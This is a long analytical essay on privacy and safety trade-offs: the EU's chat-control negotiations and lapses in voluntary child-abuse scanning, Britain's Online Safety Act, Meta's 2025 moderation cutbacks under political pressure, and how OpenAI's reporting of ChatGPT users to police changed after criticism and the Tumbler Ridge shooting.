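Critics continued to oppose the law, and to call it by the same name, after compulsory scanning was dropped. In December 2026, Breyer (2026) still warned of "mass scanning" in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, and reported that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists had signed an open letter against the plans.

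### Britain keeps the power and postpones its use

Britain had the same argument on a smaller scale. Its Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, require a service to use accredited technology to find child abuse material, including in private messages. Ofcom can also require a company to make its best efforts to develop such technology.

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, said in February 2023 that the company would "absolutely, 100% walk" if the law forced it to weaken its encryption. WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, said his company would refuse to comply and would rather be blocked in Britain. On 6 September, late in the bill's passage, the government told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue such a notice only if this was "technically feasible" and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy.

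The companies could read the statement as an admission that no suitable technology existed, while the government could say that it had changed nothing, and the power did stay in the Act. Both companies were still operating in Britain when the Act became law in October. The threat worked partly because it was credible. Privacy is Signal's main selling point, and few ministers would want to explain the loss of WhatsApp to voters.

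### Two gaps in the law

Unusually for this subject, people can measure the effects of a change in European law on voluntary message scanning.

The ePrivacy Directive, an EU law on confidential communications, prohibits monitoring messages without the users' consent. For years it applied to telephone companies but not to apps. On 21 December 2020, a new telecoms code extended it to messaging, webmail and internet telephony, which had the side effect of removing the legal basis for scanning messages for child abuse images. In response, Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU for these images, while Google, Microsoft and several smaller companies continued.

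According to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, reports for EU countries fell by about 58 per cent as a result. Facebook's decision could have such an effect because the company was then making more than 90 per cent of the reports NCMEC received worldwide. The EU adopted its temporary exemption in July 2021 and later extended it to 3 April 2026.

As that date approached, the Commission and the governments wanted a two-year extension. MLex's *Tech firms say temporary EU rules to detect child abuse content* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, LinkedIn, Snapchat, Meta and TikTok also asked for an extension. Parliament refused it on 26 March. According to Breyer, whom Tsai quotes, members had first rejected the automated assessment of unknown material by a single vote. The IWF's chief technology officer had written a blog post headed "Europe is about to make it illegal to protect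 children online". Breyer celebrated the end of mass surveillance.

Almost everyone on the child-protection side predicted a repeat of 2020. Eurochild's *Joint Statement on the end of EU legal basis to detect CSA* (2026) warned that reports would "drop dramatically". The head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concerns in a press release, which Agence Europe covered in *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. Germany's federal police, the BKA, also expected a drastic fall in reports.

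The biggest companies kept scanning, although the predictions had depended on companies stopping. In a joint statement published the day the exemption expired, Microsoft's *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety* (2026), Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap called the lapse an "irresponsible failure" and promised to "continue to take voluntary action" on their messaging services. TikTok and LinkedIn had signed the plea in March but did not join this statement. LinkedIn's absence may mean little, since Microsoft owns it, and TikTok's absence does not show that it stopped scanning.

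The clearest figures come from Germany. *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, contains the government's answers to a member of parliament and the BKA's answers to the site. In late June the BKA was still receiving more than 10,000 reports a month from NCMEC. The number had dipped slightly, but it had always fluctuated, and the BKA said it could not yet establish a concrete link between the dip and the end of the exemption.

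The IWF updated its page after the EU restored the exemption on 31 July. The page still cites the 58 per cent fall of 2020 to show the effect of a lapse, and gives no figure for the seventeen-week lapse in 2026.

Meta's decision explains much of the difference, because Facebook's withdrawal was the one that mattered in 2020. The company also had more legal support the second time. According to Meister, the companies now relied on the Digital Services Act, the EU's newer law for online platforms, or on their own terms of service. Press coverage collected in IWF's *‘Irresponsible failure’* described them as caught between two laws, because the Digital Services Act still made them responsible for removing illegal content. It is doubtful that terms of service amount to the consent the ePrivacy Directive requires. Supporters of scanning also disagreed about the law. NCMEC wrote that platforms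 were "no longer able" to detect the material voluntarily, while the IWF says that detection is not explicitly prohibited without the exemption.

Concern for their reputations probably also encouraged the companies to keep scanning. Any company that stopped in April 2026 would have done so after campaigners had spent five years quoting the 58 per cent figure, and with almost 250 child-rights organisations watching. By continuing, the companies could leave the blame with Parliament. None of them has said this was the reason.

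The comparison has weaknesses. The German numbers cover one country for a few months. They also include reports about public posts and stored files, which never depended on the exemption, so the total could partly hide a fall in reports about private messages. Meta had also begun encrypting Messenger chats by default in December 2023, so it had fewer messages to scan and fewer reports to lose than Facebook had in 2020.

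### What a fall in reports means

Child-protection campaigners often stress, correctly, that fewer reports do not mean less abuse. The end of Facebook's scanning in December 2020 did not make offenders stop. But the campaigners also treat the 58 per cent fall in reports as a measure of undetected abuse, which is harder to defend.

Each report records that a company found a file or a conversation. The number of reports isn't a count of children or offenders, because the same picture can produce thousands of them. Facebook examined what it had reported to NCMEC in October and November 2020, just before the first gap. More than 90 per cent was identical or very similar to material it had already reported, and copies of six videos made up more than half. If the missing reports of early 2021 were similar, most would have been about pictures the police already knew about.

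The reports might still have alerted the police to people they didn't know about. Someone who forwards a well-known video may be abusing a child at home, and the report may be the only thing that leads the police there. So the loss was real, but as with Apple's cancelled scan, the number of reports does not show how large it was.

Only slightly more than half of the reports that reach Germany's BKA concern anything criminal. Donata Vogtschmidt, the member of parliament who requested the figures, called the rest false reports that intrude on the intimate privacy of minors in particular. "False" may be too strong, because American companies report under American law, and something illegal there can be lawful in Germany. Even so, people whose pictures are lawful in Germany still have their privacy invaded when those pictures reach the police.

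The IWF has a better argument for scanning than the report totals. An image can be added to a list of known images only after somebody finds it, and generative AI now produces abuse images that are on no list. This is a reason to scan private messages with classifiers as well as lists, although opponents object to classifiers most.

### A company's choice and a state's order

The two gaps show how much voluntary scanning depends on a few companies. Facebook's choice in 2020 removed most of the EU's reports at once, which should worry anyone who wants children protected. In 2026, four companies kept scanning after Parliament had voted not to renew their permission, and people who want companies to answer to the law should find that worrying. Neither episode can show how compulsory scanning would work, because no EU country was enforcing detection orders at the time.

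A state order would be steadier than voluntary scanning and would reach companies that prefer not to scan. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that only Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app for young people, currently use the exemption. Courts could also review an order. But it would apply to services such as Signal, whose users chose them because nobody else can read their messages, and a future government could ask to expand it. When a company scans by choice, people who object can at least move to a competitor.

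That freedom is limited if most of one's friends use the same app. Scanning is voluntary for the provider but not for the user, and the president of the German Bar Association, Stefan von Raumer, argues in Reuter's article that the provider's choice does not make mass surveillance compatible with the rule of law. He wants private messages searched only for known material, on concrete suspicion and with a judge's order.

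Parliament has moved towards the same view, reversing the original dispute. In 2022 the argument was whether the state could compel companies to scan. By June 2026, according to Meister's *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026), the governments wanted to let services choose to scan all users, while Parliament wanted to require them to scan suspects.

| | Who decides | Whose messages | What the software looks for | Encrypted messages |
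|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2022 | A court or independent authority | Everyone on the service, or on part of it | Known images, new images, grooming | Included |
| Governments, late 2026 | The company | Everyone on the service | At least nine countries want all three kinds; others want less | Provisionally excluded, now in dispute |
| Parliament, late 2026 | A judge | Specific suspects | Known images | Excluded |

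Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission failed to agree on private messages when they met on 29 September. The Council's negotiators had no mandate to accept Parliament's proposed orders against specific people, according to Alexandersson's summary of the Council's note on the meeting. Some governments opposed such orders, while others opposed any order that would lead to indiscriminate scanning. According to the anoni.net community, a German diplomatic cable of 18 November records France and Hungary insisting that grooming be covered, and the Commission's representative complaining that legal uncertainty kept some providers from searching at scale.

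Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of December, called Parliament's negotiators "hardline" and wanted to move the talks to a higher political level. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reported that Ireland was considering bypassing the negotiators. The Irish presidency denied having contacted the leaders of Parliament's political groups.

Encryption had seemed settled because all three institutions had provisionally agreed by June to leave encrypted messages out. But a leak on 1 December showed that Ireland had proposed deleting the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter reported the next day that the German Bar Association had warned this could allow client-side scanning. The governments' ambassadors met that day to discuss their position, and the negotiators are due to meet again on 8 December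 2026. If they fail to agree, the temporary exemption still runs until 3 April 2028.

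## Did platforms cut moderation because it was called censorship?

In Europe, campaigners objected to companies reading private messages. In the United States, the fiercest argument has been over content moderation, in which a platform removes, labels or demotes users' posts under its rules. Critics object to these actions as censorship. Few people mind that the company can see the posts, because most are public.

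Platforms cut moderation while politicians were attacking it as censorship, but the attacks do not explain every cut equally well. Twitter's new owner already believed the accusation when he bought the company, and he also needed to save money. Meta's January 2025 changes are the clearest case of a company giving in to political pressure, although Meta also had good evidence that it was removing too many harmless posts.

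### A government board and a new owner

On 27 April 2022 the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board to coordinate its work on false information, such as the lies smugglers tell migrants. The board had no power to remove posts, but the department explained its purpose badly and said little about its limits. Republican politicians and commentators called it a "Ministry of Truth", after the propaganda office in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and many personally attacked its director, the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz. The department paused the board on 18 May, Jankowicz resigned, and the department abolished the board in August.

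Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter, now X, on 27 October 2022. He laid off about half the staff a week later, and in November the company stopped enforcing its rules against false claims about COVID-19. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, later used its legal powers to obtain staffing figures, which showed that by May 2023 the company had cut its trust and safety staff by 30 per cent worldwide and its safety engineers by 80 per cent.

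The "Twitter Files" came after most of these cuts. From 2 December Musk gave internal documents to a group of journalists, who published them in instalments. The first, by Matt Taibbi, covered Twitter's decision in October 2020, reversed within two days, to block links to a New York Post story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Taibbi said he had seen no evidence that the government was involved in the decision. Later instalments did show the FBI and other agencies flagging posts and accounts for Twitter to review, and Twitter staff limiting the reach of some accounts without telling their owners.

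Public backlash explains little of Twitter's cuts to moderation. Musk had criticised the company's moderation before he bought it, and he said the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Its reputation with advertisers was a reason to keep the moderators, since many advertisers left because they feared their ads would appear beside abuse.

### What the Supreme Court did and did not decide

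Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued the Biden administration for pressing platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. A district judge ordered officials to stop in July 2023, and an appeals court largely agreed. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision 6–3 on 26 June 2024.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) on standing, the requirement that people who sue show an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The plaintiffs wanted an order about future conduct, so they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict their posts because of government pressure, which they failed to do. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that officials had played a role in at least some moderation decisions, but that the platforms "had independent incentives to moderate content". The platforms had begun restricting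 the plaintiffs' COVID-19 posts before the government communications at issue, and they continued to enforce their rules after the pressure had subsided.

The Court said it lacked jurisdiction to reach the merits, as the National Constitution Center stressed in its account of the case. It therefore did not decide whether officials had broken the law. People misread the ruling when they cite it as proof that no censorship took place, or when they cite the lower courts' findings as if they still stood.

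In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito (2024) described a moderation decision that looks strongly linked to government. In February 2021, after what a company document called "tense conversations with the new Administration", Facebook began removing posts claiming that the virus had come from a laboratory. It dropped the rule in May, when scientists and officials were treating the question as open. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote to Congress in August 2024 that the administration had repeatedly and wrongly pressured the company, but that the decisions had been Meta's own.

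The case ended in a settlement with the Trump administration, which agreed with the plaintiffs' account of what the Biden administration had done. The March 2026 *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars the Surgeon General and two federal agencies for ten years from threatening five platforms with punishment to get protected speech taken down. It covers only the plaintiffs' posts, lets officials share information and criticise posts, and contains no admission about the facts. Particle News reported that Judge Terry Doughty, who had issued the original order, approved the decree. Techdirt's *The Missouri v. Biden ‘Settlement’ Is A Fake Victory* called it an attempt to make a clear loss look like a win. The terms are certainly much narrower than the celebrations suggested.

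### The end of a research centre's election work

The Stanford Internet Observatory, founded in 2019, studied how people abuse online platforms. During the 2020 election it helped run a partnership that tracked false claims about voting and reported some of them to the platforms. By the partnership's own count, platforms labelled, restricted or removed about 35 per cent of the links it reported. Critics saw the partnership as a way for the government to have posts removed through a university, partly because it had worked with federal officials. The researchers answered that they had no power over the platforms, which ignored most of what they reported.

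A House committee led by the Republican Jim Jordan subpoenaed Stanford in 2023, and two of the plaintiffs in Missouri v. Biden sued researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory. The observatory's director, Alex Stamos, left that November. By June 2024 the university had let staff contracts lapse, including research manager Renée DiResta's, and the observatory stopped its election work. Stanford denied closing it because of outside pressure and said its founding grants were running out. Both explanations may be true, since a centre facing subpoenas and large legal bills is harder to fund. The observatory had also found child abuse images in a dataset used to train AI image generators. Stanford said the child-safety work would continue, but the observatory had lost much of its staff and leadership.

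### What Meta changed in January 2025

Meta announced its changes on 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. They affected several separate parts of its moderation.

- *Fact-checking.* Meta stopped paying independent organisations in the United States to check viral posts. It had labelled the posts they rated false and shown them to fewer people. It replaced them with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections.
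- *Automated detection.* Software had searched for nearly every kind of violation. For less serious ones, Meta would now mostly wait for a user to report the post. It would keep searching for serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and scams.
- *Thresholds.* Meta required more confidence that a post broke the rules before removing it. It raised the scores its classifiers needed and sometimes added further layers of review.
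- *The rules.* Meta lifted some restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender. It allowed users, for instance, to call gay or transgender people mentally ill.
- *Political posts.* Meta had been limiting how much political content it recommended, and stopped doing so.

Zuckerberg acknowledged the main trade-off in his video announcement, saying that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also take down fewer innocent people's posts.

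Critics of moderation had a real grievance. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) stated that in December 2024 the company was removing millions of items a day, and that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. The EFF, which had fought Apple's scanner, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused errors, and pointed to reports that some of these errors had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. It hoped Meta would relax its restrictions for everyone, not only on subjects popular with the American right.

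Evidence that the rules were politically biased is weaker. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 election. Twitter later suspended users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag at 4.4 times the rate of those who had shared a pro-Biden one. But the pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when a politically balanced group of ordinary people, or only Republicans, judged the sites. A neutral rule against sharing such links would still have led to more suspensions among pro-Trump users. Unequal suspension rates therefore cannot prove bias, though the study does not prove that Twitter was neutral.

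### Fewer mistakes and fewer removals

Meta publishes two measures that help show what happened next. Precision is the share of its removals that were correct, and prevalence is the estimated share of content views that were of posts breaking its rules. At a prevalence of 0.1 per cent, ten in every 10,000 views are of posts that break the rules.

| Period | Mistaken removals | Violent and graphic content on Facebook (share of views) | Meta's explanation for the change in violent content |
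|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | US mistakes down by half | About 0.09% | More sharing of it, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Spring 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% | Higher | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Summer 2025 | Under 10% of removals on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
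| Late 2025 | Similar, apart from a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection software |
| Spring 2026 | About 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta acknowledged that its effort to reduce moderation mistakes had let more violent content through, and said it had since taken steps to limit the increase. Bullying on Facebook also rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07 to 0.07–0.08 per cent of views, which Meta attributed to a spike in March.

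By spring 2026 the figure for violent content was about three times that of late 2024, but that does not mean the policy tripled it. Reviewers changed how they labelled the samples in summer 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), so later figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributed the fall at the end of 2025 to adjustments to its detection software, which suggests that detection affects the figure. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) shows that the rise the following spring also occurred on Instagram, as one would expect if wars or attacks caused it.

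The fall in mistakes is also less impressive than it sounds, because a company can make fewer mistakes by removing fewer posts. Suppose Meta removes 100 posts, 15 of them wrongly, then changes its rules and removes 50, five of them wrongly. Mistakes fall by two thirds, but correct removals also fall, from 85 to 45. Social Media Today made this objection when it noticed a steep drop in Meta's action against bullying.

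Meta's numbers fit that pattern. On the most generous reading, its error rate fell from 20 per cent to 10, which alone would only halve the number of mistakes. Most of the rest of a 75 per cent fall in mistakes would have to come from removing fewer posts. The comparison is rough, because the 75 per cent is for the United States and the later error rates are global. Particle News reported that Meta still made at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, after the changes.

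Precision covers only posts that Meta removed, so it doesn't measure how many harmful posts the company missed. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company's own reviewers label the samples. Prevalence depends on the rules, and SMEX, a digital-rights group based in Beirut, pointed out that when Meta permits more, fewer posts count as violations. Insults that Meta began allowing in January 2025, for example, no longer count toward prevalence even though they can stay on Facebook.

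Meta did not relax its search for child abuse, and nobody with influence in Washington was calling that search censorship. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent NCMEC more than 1.7 million reports in the first quarter of 2025 and more than 2.6 million in the fourth. The number of reports is a poor measure of abuse, as the European figures showed, but a company cutting back on this work would be unlikely to report so much more.

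### Threats against members of Congress

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that wants stricter moderation, ran the best-known outside test of Meta's changes. It collected nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of Congress, from the six months before and after the changes. In June 2026 it reported that violent threats had quadrupled (The Star, *Watchdog*, 2026). ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals, put the total number of abusive comments at 24,000 before the changes and 78,000 after.

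But the total number of comments also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). As a share of all comments, the change in the CCDH's counts is smaller.

| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 10,000 comments before | Per 10,000 comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
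| Hate, such as racist or sexist slurs | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |
| All abuse | 24,000 | 78,000 | 109 | 139 |

As a share of comments, threats and slurs became roughly 70 per cent more common, while bullying did not become more common. The raw count still matters to the politicians, since getting four death threats instead of one is no less worrying when ordinary comments have increased too. Meta's decision to recommend more political posts probably produced some of the extra comments, so Meta bears some responsibility for the volume too. Trump's first months back in office would have produced angrier comments under any rules.

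The CCDH sorted the comments with AI models that were wrong about 21 per cent of the time, which is a high error rate for something as rare as a threat. Meta questioned the conclusions and said the prevalence of hate speech had been stable throughout 2025. Ynetnews reported that many of the comments the CCDH had highlighted disappeared shortly before publication. If Meta removed them, they probably broke rules it still had, and its software was no longer finding them.

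### Washington turns against moderators

On his first day back in office, Trump signed an order that accused the previous administration of censoring Americans through the platforms. On 20 February 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, opened an inquiry into "tech censorship", which it called "potentially illegal". It asked the public about practices such as "shadow banning", in which a platform hides someone's posts from others without saying so. The law firm Wiley, in *FTC Seeks Comment on Tech Content Moderation Policies* (2025), expected further investigations.

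The legal threat was weaker than the rhetoric suggested. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided in July 2024, a majority of the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment protects choosing which posts to show as a form of expression. The FTC could still pursue a company that misled its users about its rules, and even an investigation that fails is expensive. In September 2025, YouTube told Jordan's committee that it would offer a way to return to creators it had banned under COVID-19 and election rules it had since dropped.

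The administration also used immigration law. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025) dates the first step to 28 May 2025, when Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners responsible for censoring protected speech in the United States. TIME's *New U.S. Visa Restrictions Target Foreign Officials Over Social Media ‘Censorship’* reported that Rubio's first examples were officials who threatened Americans with arrest over posts or demanded that American platforms apply foreign rules worldwide. Foreign officials have no obvious right to do either, so that part of the policy is easier to defend.

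Accusations of censorship soon affected ordinary staff. In December 2025 the State Department told consulates to check the CVs and LinkedIn profiles of people applying for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners, and to refuse those who had helped to "censor" Americans. *Trump's Visa Ban on Content Moderators Aids America's Adversaries* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says this work included fact-checking, content moderation and online safety. Read literally, that could include someone whose job was to find child abuse images. On 23 December the department barred five people from the United States, including the former European commissioner Thierry Breton and the CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed. The French and German governments called the bans intimidation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Sanctions Former EU Official,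 Others in Swipe at Europe* (2025).

A group of technology researchers sued in March 2026, and on 14 July Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. He wrote that non-citizens could reasonably fear for their immigration status "simply because they work in content moderation" (quoted in Raymond, 2026, *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers*). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* reports that some researchers had already cut back their work or withdrawn from public advocacy. The institute represents the plaintiffs, but its account is plausible because a researcher on a visa has far more to lose than a platform does.

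### Why Meta did it

Barrett asked in her opinion whether officials had pressed a particular company about a particular subject before it acted, and whether the company had reasons of its own. These questions are also useful for examining Meta's motives, since they apply equally when the pressure is to remove less.

The evidence of political pressure on Meta is strong. In a book published in September 2024, Trump threatened Zuckerberg with life in prison if he interfered in the election. Ponca City Now's *Meta Eliminates Fact-Checking Program, Scaling Back Content Moderation* recounted that after Trump won, Zuckerberg dined with him, gave $1 million to his inaugural fund and put Trump's ally Dana White on Meta's board. Asked on the day of the announcement whether Meta was responding to his threats, Trump said "probably". PBS reported that Zuckerberg acknowledged politics was part of the reason.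 *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term* (Isaac and Schleifer, 2025) described a company repairing its relations with conservatives, and Platformer ran the blunter headline *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*.

Meta also had its own reasons. In December 2024 it complained publicly about its error rate, and its figures supported the complaint. Zuckerberg had defended free expression at length in a 2019 speech, but ASIS International notes that he also argued that year that rules against intimidation protected speech, because they stopped people being frightened into silence. He had known both arguments for years, and the election changed which one he acted on.

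Meta's changes point to different motives. A company that sincerely wanted fewer mistakes would raise its thresholds for removing posts. Letting users call gay people mentally ill changes the rules rather than reducing mistakes in enforcing them. Ending the fact-checking programme would also do little to prevent wrongful removals, since the fact-checkers did not remove posts. Meta ended it only in the United States, whose government it had most reason to fear.

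Saving money on fact-checkers and moderators seems a minor motive at Meta, which in the same month announced plans to invest more than $60 billion that year, mostly in AI and data centres. It has since moved towards newer AI systems that should need fewer human reviewers. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that one of them found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. If such gains hold more widely, Meta could catch more harmful posts while removing fewer harmless ones, which would weaken its justification for dropping rules in 2025.

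Platforms' fear of the government, or hope of its favour, best explains when they cut moderation and why they made the most political changes. They also cared about their reputation, but mainly with the incoming government, and there was no comparable backlash from ordinary users.

### What people want removed

*Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva et al., 2023) tested public opinion with a conjoint experiment, which varies the details of invented cases at random to find out which ones affect people's choices. The 2,564 American participants judged posts that denied the Holocaust, the 2020 election result, climate change or the safety of vaccines. The researchers varied who had posted the falsehood, that person's party and number of followers, how much harm it did, and whether the person had done it before.

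Participants chose to remove the post in 71 per cent of cases about the Holocaust, 69 per cent about the election, 66 per cent about vaccines and 58 per cent about climate change. They were less willing to suspend the account. Serious harm and repeated offences made them more likely to act, while the poster's party and number of followers made little or no difference. Republicans were less willing than Democrats or independents to remove posts on all four subjects.

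The researchers told participants that the posts were false, so the experiment left out the hardest part of real moderation, which is deciding whether a post is false. When Facebook removed claims about a laboratory leak, people disagreed about whether those claims were false. In a 2023 experiment with false headlines, Ruth Appel, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that disagreement over facts was only part of the partisan divide. Even Republicans who agreed that a headline was false were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed, and more than twice as likely to call its removal censorship.

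People are also more tolerant of rudeness than of dangerous falsehoods. Franziska Pradel and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments in which nearly 9,000 Americans read uncivil, intolerant or threatening posts. Participants were more willing to see severe posts moderated, but their support for moderating toxic posts was limited overall. These results give some support to Meta's decision to stop looking for minor insults, but they are a weaker defense of its failure to catch death threats.

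So the politicians who objected most loudly did not speak for most Americans on election lies or vaccines, but they did reflect a preference among their own voters. They also appealed to a suspicion of platforms that extends well beyond those voters. In a 2024 survey by the Pew Research Center, 83 per cent of Americans, including roughly three quarters of Democrats, thought it likely that platforms intentionally censor political views the companies dislike. Many of the same people must want false posts removed and distrust the companies that would remove them. None of the experiments asked participants how many harmless posts they would accept losing to catch one harmful one, which is the choice Meta faced.

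## How did OpenAI's reporting of users to the police change under opposite criticisms?

In January 2025, the critics Meta most needed to please all wanted less moderation. OpenAI, by contrast, has faced opposite complaints about reporting users to the police. In August 2025, people criticized it for reporting some ChatGPT users. In February 2026, after a user killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, it faced criticism for not having told the police about that user.

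OpenAI conceded far more to the critics who wanted more reporting. It never stopped referring users to the police, and it loosened its published criteria for doing so. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, whereas the Wall Street Journal had put the usual number at 15 to 30 a year.

### One passage in a long post

OpenAI made the disclosure on 26 August 2025 in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post about how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The company was under pressure over several deaths. The parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself were suing it, and the Wall Street Journal reported that a man had killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions.

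Most of the post was about suicide, but a short passage dealt with danger to other people. When OpenAI detected users planning to harm others, it sent their conversations to a small team that could ban their accounts. If the reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company might report them to the police. It did not report people who were a danger only to themselves, because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

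Al-Sibai's article for the technology site Futurism, *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, collected reactions. Some were jokes about Stalin, but others were specific objections.

One criticism was that the reporting could be used for swatting, in which someone invents an emergency to send armed police to another person's home. A hoaxer could pose as the victim and type threats into ChatGPT. A reviewer who reads the whole conversation and checks the account's history should catch a clumsy attempt, but a patient hoaxer could build up a convincing history first.

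Critics also asked how OpenAI could tell emergency services where a user was. In *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, the German site heise online asked whether OpenAI would contact the police where the user lived or where the company has its headquarters. An IP address usually gives only a rough area, which may be enough for an investigation but is little use to an ambulance or a patrol car.

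The objection to sending armed police is harder to answer, because it applies even when a report is accurate. Officers with little training in calming people down can make a mental-health crisis worse, and Al-Sibai noted that earlier that year police had killed a man in a crisis linked to a chatbot. OpenAI's decision not to report self-harm cases only partly addressed this objection, since someone in a psychotic episode may also threaten relatives.

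Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried that defence lawyers, who write about crimes all day, could not safely use an AI tool for their clients' cases if it might report what they type. Others expected the reporting to spread to more kinds of case as the public, companies and governments pressed for it. Reporting did later expand under such pressure, though few of them would have dismissed the event that prompted it.

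Ari Cohn, a lawyer at a free-speech group, was less sympathetic. He thought closer monitoring was the predictable result of people blaming OpenAI for what unwell users did, suing it and campaigning against it. OpenAI was already facing criticism for reporting too little. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) described a 29-year-old woman who had used ChatGPT to help write her suicide note. ChatGPT did not encourage her, but it also did not alert anyone to the danger, which a human therapist would have had to do.

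It is hard to say how widespread the anger was. Al-Sibai quoted objections from a novelist, academics, lawyers and ordinary users, but these don't show how many people agreed. ChatGPT kept growing, from about 700 million weekly users that August to 800 million in October, according to OpenAI.

### A therapist's confidentiality

Shortly before the disclosure, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that people talking to ChatGPT should have the kind of privacy they have with a therapist, a lawyer or a doctor. The referrals seemed to Al-Sibai to contradict this.

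The contradiction is only partial, because Altman was mainly concerned with legal privilege, which stops a court from forcing a professional to reveal what a client said. Privilege would not by itself prevent OpenAI from going to the police on its own initiative. Therapists' confidentiality also has exceptions for serious threats, so a company could promise similar confidentiality and still refer users to the police.

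The comparison is weaker on how threats are discovered. A therapist hears a threat from a patient in the room who knows who is listening. OpenAI ran software over every user's conversations to look for threats and passed transcripts to a review team the users had never met. No therapist does either, so someone who took Altman's comparison at face value would have been surprised to learn of these practices.

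On 16 September 2025, three weeks after the disclosure, Altman again argued for something like privilege, with exceptions that included threats to someone's life and plans to harm others. He also wrote that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them and the danger was imminent, would contact the authorities. In August the company had said it referred no self-harm cases to the police, so the first change after the backlash was to allow police contact in a new kind of case. OpenAI was by then facing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, which probably influenced the change more than complaints about surveillance did.

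### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

When OpenAI published the August post, it had already made the decision that would do most damage to its reputation.

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. Software flagged the posts and sent them to staff. *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, says that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police and that management decided against it. OpenAI banned the account. A spokesperson later said the activity had not met the company's threshold for alerting police, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

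Van Rootselaar opened a second account and went on using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it did not know about that account until after the shooting.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

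The reviewers in June could not know what the user would do, and many people describe gun violence to a chatbot for a story, a game or no good reason, so the decision looks more obviously wrong in hindsight than it would have at the time. The classifier flagged the user, the flag reached trained people, and some of them thought it serious enough for the police. The failure came at the last step, when the company had to decide how much evidence justified a call.

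Nobody can say whether that call would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had a report about a troubled teenager eight months before the attack, and their response would have depended on what else they knew and what Canadian law allowed.

### What the August backlash could have caused

OpenAI's June decision to stay silent came two months before the August backlash, so the backlash cannot have caused it.

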